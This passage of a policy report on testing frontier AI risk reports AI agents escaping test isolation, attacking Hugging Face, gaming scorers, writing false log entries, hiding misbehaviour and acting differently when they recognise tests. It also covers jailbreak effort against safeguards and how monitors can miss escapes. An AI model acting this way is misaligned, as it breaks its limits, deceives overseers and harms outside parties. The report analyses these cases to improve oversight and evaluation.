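The three successes show that the model can complete this attack, but not how reliably. If a framework set the threshold at a 50% success rate, neither result would establish whether the model had reached it, because both intervals include 50%. Even 60 successes in 100 runs would leave the lower end of the interval just below 50%, and those runs could use up to 10 billion tokens.

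The numbers are also weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. If both versions were equally capable and had nine successes in 20 runs between them, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. AISI has other evidence of improvement, since the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete a second simulated network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

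The hypothetical first row shows why it is so hard to rule out a dangerous capability. A model that failed all ten runs could still have a true success rate of 31%. At that rate, an attacker who used it ten times would have a 97.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

The average number of steps a model completes is more informative than its number of complete runs. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in the first test, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Two models that never finished could differ just as much and still get the same pass-or-fail score.

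AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that many companies use, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Even ten successes in ten attempts would therefore not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires attacks on hardened targets. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better than AISI did.

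Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos. Some point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its release. AISI's results fit the claim that the models have similar abilities, since GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The lack of a catastrophe is a weaker argument, because a model can have a dangerous ability that nobody has used successfully yet, and safeguards or good defences may have prevented attacks.

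### A trial with laboratory novices

Simulated networks can test what a model does alone, but the biological thresholds for novices concern what a person can do with a model's help. The most direct way to test that is to put people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a representative on the trial's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

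The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks, everyone worked alone on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

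Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The ratio of the two success rates is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The people with AI did slightly worse, but if only two more of them had finished, they would have done slightly better. The interval is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters and with models more than doubling them.

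The trial is good evidence that these models don't triple a novice's chance of success, but it can't rule out that they double it. The frameworks set the threshold at "meaningful" help without specifying a multiple, so two people could read the same result and disagree about whether the models had crossed it.

The trial was too small because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

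Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. A larger share of the AI group also got through 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, counting each stage separately. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

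Question-and-answer tests would have suggested much more danger, because leading models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks. The novices often couldn't get that performance out of them. The models gave wrong genetic sequences and materials for one task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues conclude that benchmarks may overestimate how much a model helps an untrained person. This is a fair criticism of thresholds based on test scores, including the ones OpenAI used for Astra's High rating.

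The trial ended in August 2025, and its participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks or so. It is therefore not evidence that Astra or Mythos 5.1 is harmless, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Eight weeks of laboratory work is also longer than some companies leave between releases, so requiring every new model to pass such a trial would either make releases much slower or produce results that are always out of date.

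### Vague and movable thresholds

Critics object that a company can interpret words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" however it likes, and can rewrite them when a model gets close to the threshold. There is some evidence for both parts of this objection. *Section 2* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 framework relies less on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records a later change, which Anthropic calls a clarification. The CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams that include experts. It now requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon, which sounds considerably harder.

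Anthropic had adopted the new wording by late May 2026. In June, it said that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It still put the model below the CB-2 threshold, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. The judgement would have been harder to defend under the old wording. There is no evidence that Anthropic changed the definition for this reason, and the new version may be easier to test, because experts can ask whether a model could replace a particular kind of specialist.

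Developers reply that they have to revise their threat models as evidence comes in. Microsoft, quoted by METR, defends qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of risk is still developing. The novice trial supports this argument, since a company that had fixed its threshold to cell culture in 2024 would have been testing for the wrong skill. Experts had expected cell culture to be a serious obstacle because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half the internet group managed it. Two other tasks turned out to be much harder than expected.

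This is a good argument for changing a threshold between models, but a poor one for changing it after seeing a model's results. AISI said it eventually wanted to define in advance which results would count as above each threshold. A framework could require this and still allow revisions, as long as the company also judged its next model by the old definition. OpenAI did something similar when it replaced two biology tests and reported Astra's scores on the old ones a final time. If Anthropic's new wording of CB-2 is only a clarification, Mythos 5 should get the same verdict under the old and new versions, and the company could publish both verdicts.

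## Testing whether safeguards hold

Once a developer treats a model as dangerous, its framework calls for safeguards, and testers need to find out whether they work. Safeguards on the public product include training the model to refuse and adding classifiers to block harmful requests and answers. Inside the company, staff isolate the model during tests and monitor what it does. Testers can't count the attacks that safeguards prevented, but they can measure the share of harmful requests blocked, the share of harmless requests blocked by mistake, the hours an expert needs to defeat the safeguards, and the time the company takes to notice and stop an incident.

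### Refusals and expert hours

Refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests have to be read together. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reported that the model responded safely to about 98% of clearly harmful requests and refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless ones. Those requests were mostly straightforward, and the figures are very different when testers try to get around the safeguards.

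Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a model's safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) with 10,000 prompts designed to defeat them. An older Claude model blocked 14% of the prompts by itself and 95.6% with classifiers added. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 24%.

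AISI measures how much effort experts need to defeat safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it said its testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they had examined. The time needed to defeat the biological safeguards rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

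That is a large improvement, but seven hours is still only a working day for a specialist. The figure also depends on the testers' skill and what they already know about the system. Once one attacker finds a method, others can reuse it without repeating the work, so a requirement based on expert hours should also limit how long the developer takes to fix a weakness after someone reports it.

These figures are all from 2025 and cover models that developers have since replaced, so they are more useful as examples of how to measure safeguards than as evidence of how strong current safeguards are.

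### What a clean test can rule out

The formula used earlier for leaks, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that a safeguard with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

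| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

With one failure in 3,000 trials, the limit rises to about 1 in 630, or about 15,800 failures in ten million uses. To show that a safeguard would fail no more than once in ten million uses, a tester would need more than ten million trials.

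The rule of three also applies roughly to hours of expert effort. Before adopting its classifiers, Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. That result is compatible with a rate of one success per 1,000 hours. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic opened a revised version to the public in February 2025. After about 3,700 hours of attempts, four people had passed every stage, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The two results would be consistent even if the versions had been identical, because one success in 3,700 hours is well below the one per 1,000 that the first test allowed.

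### Why real use isn't a random trial

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Attackers break the first assumption because they choose their requests. If each of Anthropic's 10,000 prompts had an independent 4.4% chance of getting through, someone who tried 50 of them would have an 89% chance of at least one success. They would then keep using whatever worked, and the safeguard would fail on nearly all their later requests even if its average failure rate over all users stayed tiny.

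Failures also come in groups. A tester might build 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 ideas 30 times each. If the safeguard handles all 30 versions of an idea the same way, the test has only 100 independent trials, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above 3%, instead of those above 0.1%. A single weakness in a model can also affect millions of copies at once.

People also start to use models in ways that nobody tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on one task for a long time, and that failed in ways pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited use. Good results on short tasks would have been weak evidence of how this model would behave on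 long ones, because longer work gives a model more chances to do something unwanted.

### The July 2026 incident

Some of the worst failures of 2026 involved no public user. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it never intended to release. According to its technical report, it had switched off the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used a shared internal service that supplied software packages to communicate and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

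Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators focused on 7 to 13 July. They did not check OpenAI's report, its investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

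OpenAI's report says the agents were searching online for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both reports attribute much of the trouble to tasks that were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. A safety test that used only solvable tasks could easily have missed the behaviour.

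OpenAI also reports that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That is encouraging for users of the public product, but the same reduction in July would still have left about seven of the 700 attackers. A single agent set up the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours.

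### Requirements that could have applied before release

A rule that takes effect on release would not have covered any of this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development only at its Critical level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers models deployed externally and only "in some cases" those used internally. A requirement that covered the July tests would have to apply to isolation, monitoring, response and reporting while the developer is still experimenting.

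An isolation requirement might read: "No test workload can reach the internet or another workload, directly or through a shared service, and a red team using the developer's strongest model has tried for five days to break this isolation and failed." The five-day period is only an example. OpenAI's setup would probably have failed this requirement from 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, because the company's timeline records agents reaching outside systems through the package service that day.

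The company has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company keeps using teams of its strongest models to look for a way out. This is a sensible test, but passing it once isn't enough. On 20 September, after much of the hardening was done, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to get online. Staff change these systems all the time, so an isolation rule should require a new test after each significant change.

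Monitoring coverage is the share of runs that a monitor examines soon enough for someone to intervene. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that by August the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would need extra computing equal to 20% of the computing it monitored.

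An inspector could compare the list of runs with the monitor's records to calculate exactly what share of runs was monitored. But a monitor can cover every run and still miss bad behaviour, so the inspector should also plant known cases and count how many it catches, along with how many false alarms it raises. If a company ran 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, staff would have 30 false alarms to investigate. At half an hour each, that is 15 hours of work, and tired staff may start to dismiss real alerts.

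### How long it takes to stop

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack, as its report acknowledges.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and some forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it |
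| 5 July | An alert after an outage revealed that agents had taken control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to the same evaluation | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and connected it to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The last alert came more than eight days after the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers. But OpenAI would have done well in June under a rule that measured only the time to an alert, because the monitoring worked, even though people then decided to carry on. Under the company's new procedure, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Responders confirmed on 27 June that the activity was real, so following this procedure would probably have stopped the evaluation two weeks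 before the attack.

OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. These times depend on what counts as the escape. In OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's secrets, so the replay seems to measure from a later event. A response-time rule needs to specify which event the time is measured from.

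The replay is also a lenient test, because the people who improved the monitoring already knew what had happened. The September case is better evidence. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began to review the alert three minutes later. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI now also has a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The slowest and least certain part is still the human decision to give that command. A regulator could test that decision with unannounced, timed drills.

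### When the developer has to tell someone

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, a day after it made the connection. That was quick counting from when the company understood the incident, but slow counting from the alert in June. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

In September, OpenAI set itself deadlines for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, it allows six business days for cases that are ready to disclose, 12 for those that need a minor investigation, and longer for complicated ones. These deadlines are easy to check, but OpenAI decides which category a case belongs to, and the most serious incidents are likely to be complicated.

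The company also decides what counts as an incident to disclose. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged some other cases only after outsiders had made them public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes the company's point that the industry has no explicit shared standard for such disclosures. The company is right about this, and the lack of a standard is a good reason to write one.

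A stricter rule could require a first report to a regulator within five days of any evidence that a model under test had reached an outside system without permission, even if it did no damage. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report at the end of May, if one internal team's knowledge counted as the company's. The first report could be short. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants a full investigation to establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether the agents deceived people, what in their training caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could publish the basic facts sooner.

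### Arguing that a system is safe enough

A safety case brings such evidence together. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

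The author starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For a large training run, the main claim might be: "Continuing this run for the next month, in this computing cluster and with these tools, poses no unacceptable risk to anyone outside the company."

| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach outside systems | Break-out attempts by strong models, checks of the network settings | Unknown flaws, and settings that change during the run |
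| If it does, a monitor will notice | Planted cases, replays of earlier incidents | Behaviour that nobody has seen before |
| Staff will stop it before it does harm | Drills timed from the first sign to the shutdown | Whether people under pressure choose to stop |
| The model will rarely try to get out | Tests of its behaviour, reviews of its training tasks | Models that recognise a test, and rare behaviour in long runs |

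The last claim has the least evidence. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on a model's good behaviour during training, so it depends more heavily on isolation and monitoring. A careful argument would therefore not depend on the last claim being true.

The case can also go wrong in how it combines its claims. Suppose isolation fails in 1 run in 100, the monitor misses 1 escape in 20, and staff fail to act on 1 alert in 10. If these failures were independent, the monitor would miss an escape in 1 run in 2,000, and staff would fail to act on an escape alert in about 1 run in 1,050. Together, these give about one uncontrolled escape in 690 runs. But a model clever enough to escape may also be better at hiding from the monitor, in which case the rate could be close to 1 in 100. The case therefore needs evidence that the layers fail independently, which is harder to get than evidence about each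 layer.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or public deployment.

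Much of the proposal consists of procedures an auditor could check. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague must write a dissenting report on the case, and that the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. If someone finds a new problem that might invalidate the case, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

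The company must also keep records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later. This doesn't stop agents from creating false entries in the records. METR found some false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though all were small in scale. The safety case therefore also needs a second record that the model can't influence.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who wrote it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long record was safe. OpenAI's dissenting report is a reasonable defence against this kind of assumption, but the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for a company that loses money when a run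 stops. Outside assessors with access similar to an employee's could test the argument more independently.

The proposal doesn't define how much risk is acceptable either, so two honest reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still reach different verdicts. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later OpenAI proposal that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. That text doesn't specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Until somebody outside the company can reject a safety case, the only real way for a developer to fail the requirement is not to write one.

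## Deciding whether a test measured what it claims to measure

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from evaluations, so a reviewer has to judge whether each one measured the right thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. NIST gives the example of judging a model's mathematical reasoning by its accuracy on maths problems. An accurate model might reason well, or it might have seen similar problems in training.

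In January 2026 NIST published voluntary draft guidance on benchmarks that a computer runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results, and acknowledges that such tests can't meet every objective. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the EU and nine countries including the United States and Britain, builds on the draft in its *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* asks testers to define precisely the property they are testing before they start, say what they have left out, and explain why their tasks represent that property. Without these explanations, readers can't tell what a report's scores mean.

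### Whether the questions cover the claim

A developer can ask a model thousands of safety questions without testing for the danger that a law addresses. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six public benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code lists capabilities that companies should consider, such as hacking, and propensities (behavioural tendencies), such as discrimination. The researchers had a language model read all 194,955 benchmark questions and label each with the listed capabilities and propensities that the question tested. Experts labelled 597 of them by hand. The model's agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75 out of 1 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

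The model found no questions about evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or autonomous AI development. It found 31 about hacking and 17 about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It classified more than 100,000 questions as tests of hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. Most of these came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the labelling treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination.

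The large totals are less reliable than the zeros. The labelling model marked about 1,850 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Most of those labels are probably wrong, because that benchmark consists mainly of hard academic questions. Only 30 of the 597 questions that experts labelled came from it, so the good overall agreement could hide this mistake. The study's count of 115,700 questions in MMLU also matches the full public download, which includes nearly 100,000 practice questions. The test that developers report has about 14,000.

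Neither problem casts much doubt on the zeros. The labelling model missed about a quarter of the capability labels that experts assigned, so it may have overlooked a few relevant questions but is unlikely to have missed hundreds.

The study's main limitation is that it covered only public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from groups such as METR. They also left out some relevant public tests, including SecureBio, a biology test that their survey found in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Their result therefore shows that these six benchmarks can't support a claim about loss of control, but not that nobody tests for it. COMPL-AI had a similar difficulty when it found no suitable benchmark for six of its requirements.

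A reader can check a developer's claim by listing its parts and looking for tasks that test each one. This is useful because a company could run only BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, and truthfully say that its model had answered more than 58,000 safety questions.

### Whether the marking is correct

A relevant test can still mark right answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real problems from open-source software and runs automatic tests on its fixes. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems (about 82) had serious flaws.

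In 49 of the problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test, for example, passed only if the code had a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features the description didn't specify.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. A test that rejects correct answers makes models fail, so flawed problems were more likely to end up in this group. If the other 362 problems were sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 ÷ 500, or about 16%. None of those 362 can have tests that reject every correct fix, because o3 passed them regularly, but some could have tests that accept bad fixes, which OpenAI's audit wasn't designed to find.

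Even a 16% rate matters near the top of the scale. If the 82 problems were impossible to solve without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, and a higher score might be a reason for suspicion. The best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning referred to a software option that the tests required but the problem description did not. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

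Marking errors can also raise a model's score. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline-booking test. A score of 50% on that test is only 12 percentage points better than doing nothing, so readers need to know what a useless system would score to interpret a result.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but according to NeuronFeed, the company later found serious flaws in about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Keeping questions secret helps prevent contamination, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. But outsiders can't check a secret test's answer key for errors. A testing body could deal with this by publishing old questions once it has replaced them.

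### How a scoring rule can change the verdict

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

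METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result in two other ways. The table's last column applies a hypothetical rule that requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Are extra safeguards required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | No |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Yes, on the central estimate |
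| As success | More than 270 hours | Not stated | Yes |

The scoring rule would determine the result for any limit between about 11 and 270 hours. Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if the tester excludes the three tasks where it cheated. The model therefore reaches the 50% mark only if cheating counts as success.

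METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, with good reason, since a model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule may understate its ability. This is a serious weakness in a safety requirement, because a model that cheated more would look less capable and could be exempted from the safeguards. Leaving out these attempts seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

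The result also depends on how many cheating attempts the tester detects, and METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. A requirement should therefore set the scoring rule before the test and make the tester also report the result under the other rules. If the rules give different verdicts, the tester could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks.

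### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model might infer this from an unrealistic scenario, for example, and behave differently than it would with a real user.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. This count is a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. The International Network says measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem. It asks testers to report any awareness they see and discuss how it might affect the results.

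Another method is to show a model records of tests and of ordinary use and ask which are which. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 examples in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83 and people achieved 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That model is now old, and the result shows only that it could tell the difference when asked. To learn whether recognition changes behaviour, testers have to compare how a model behaves on similar tasks with and without signs of a test.

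METR's more recent report on Sol describes "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" but doesn't say how often this occurred, so readers can't correct Sol's results for it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases it thinks are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tester will see misbehaviour in 1% of tests (20% × 5%). If a later version recognises 98% of tests, the tester will see misbehaviour in only 0.1%. The later version would look ten times safer, but users would still get misbehaviour 5% of the time. A requirement that set a maximum rate of misbehaviour in tests could therefore reward a developer whose model is better at recognising tests.

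Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look better. If METR is right about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, the agents behaved worse because they knew about the test. So a tester who knows that a model is aware of the test still doesn't know whether to adjust the score up or down.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour so openly, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. METR might be more concerned about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it could have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes a clean test result very hard to interpret. METR says that testing before release can't settle the matter without deep access to the company's internal systems. Records of how a model behaves in ordinary work would help, because they contain fewer signs that the model is being tested.

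### Repeated runs and disagreeing graders

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports on tests of 14 models, with five runs of each task. Agents often gave different results under identical conditions, and rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. The comment recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic part of testing instead of an optional setting.

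Two agents with the same average score can pose different risks. Suppose that each completes an average of 70% of ten tasks, but one always completes the same seven while the other has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt. A company could keep the first agent away from the three tasks it fails. The second agent would have only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of completing a given task five times in a row, and the company couldn't predict when it would fail.

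Reports also need to show how uncertain their scores are. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors, and for appropriately qualified claims. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* and found that only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models.

The right confidence interval depends on what the developer is claiming. In a separate report on statistics, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on similar questions. If a model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, its score on that benchmark is exactly 80%. But if those questions are a random sample of the possible questions on a subject, the 95% interval for its accuracy on the subject is roughly 72% to 88%. A developer that claims its model is good at biology needs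 the interval for the subject, which is valid only if the questions fairly represent biology.

Developers often use another language model to grade answers that a simple program can't check. The International Network asks testers to compare such a grader with human judgements on a sample of answers. Percentage agreement can be misleading when one grade is much more common than the other. Suppose two graders each mark 5% of answers as unsafe. If they chose those answers at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, 94% agreement is then only (94 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5), or about 0.37.

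Caban examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between scorers. He chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so this rate may not apply to the whole field. He proposes a minimum agreement of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scoring that decides deployment or legal compliance. These thresholds are only one researcher's proposal, but it makes sense to require more agreement when more depends on the result. The scorers of the Transparency Index reached about 0.75 before they discussed their differences, which would meet his minimum for safety scoring but not for deployment or compliance decisions.

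High agreement between graders doesn't make a test valid, because they can consistently apply the same bad rule. Caban also argues that errors build up when an evaluation has several stages. If generating the tasks kept 70% of the valid information, simulating the users kept 80% of what was left, and grading the answers kept 75% of that, 42% would remain. He presents this as a rough way to think about the problem, and nobody has measured all three percentages for a real benchmark.

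### What a rough measure can decide

Caban is right that flawed tests can still be useful, because some decisions don't need a precise or complete measure.

A test that costs little to run can help a developer decide where to look more closely. The International Network recommends automated evaluations as a screening tool alongside human review. A company could run one on every new version of a model and send any version with an unusually high score to human experts. The company should set a low threshold for this review and not treat a score below it as proof of safety.

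Flawed tests can also reveal large changes. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, give the example of a model that suddenly loses 20 points on a benchmark after a change to its training data. Its engineers would know that something had gone wrong even if the score meant little. Both versions faced the same faulty questions, so many of the errors cancel out. The comparison doesn't work if the new version has trained on the questions or is better at recognising when it is being tested.

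A rough estimate is also good enough when it is far from the limit. All three of METR's estimates for Sol were well above four hours, and so were the lower ends of both published intervals. Sol would therefore have exceeded a four-hour limit however METR counted cheating. METR didn't consider any of the estimates robust, but it still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion seems reasonable, though it depends partly on OpenAI's scores being accurate.

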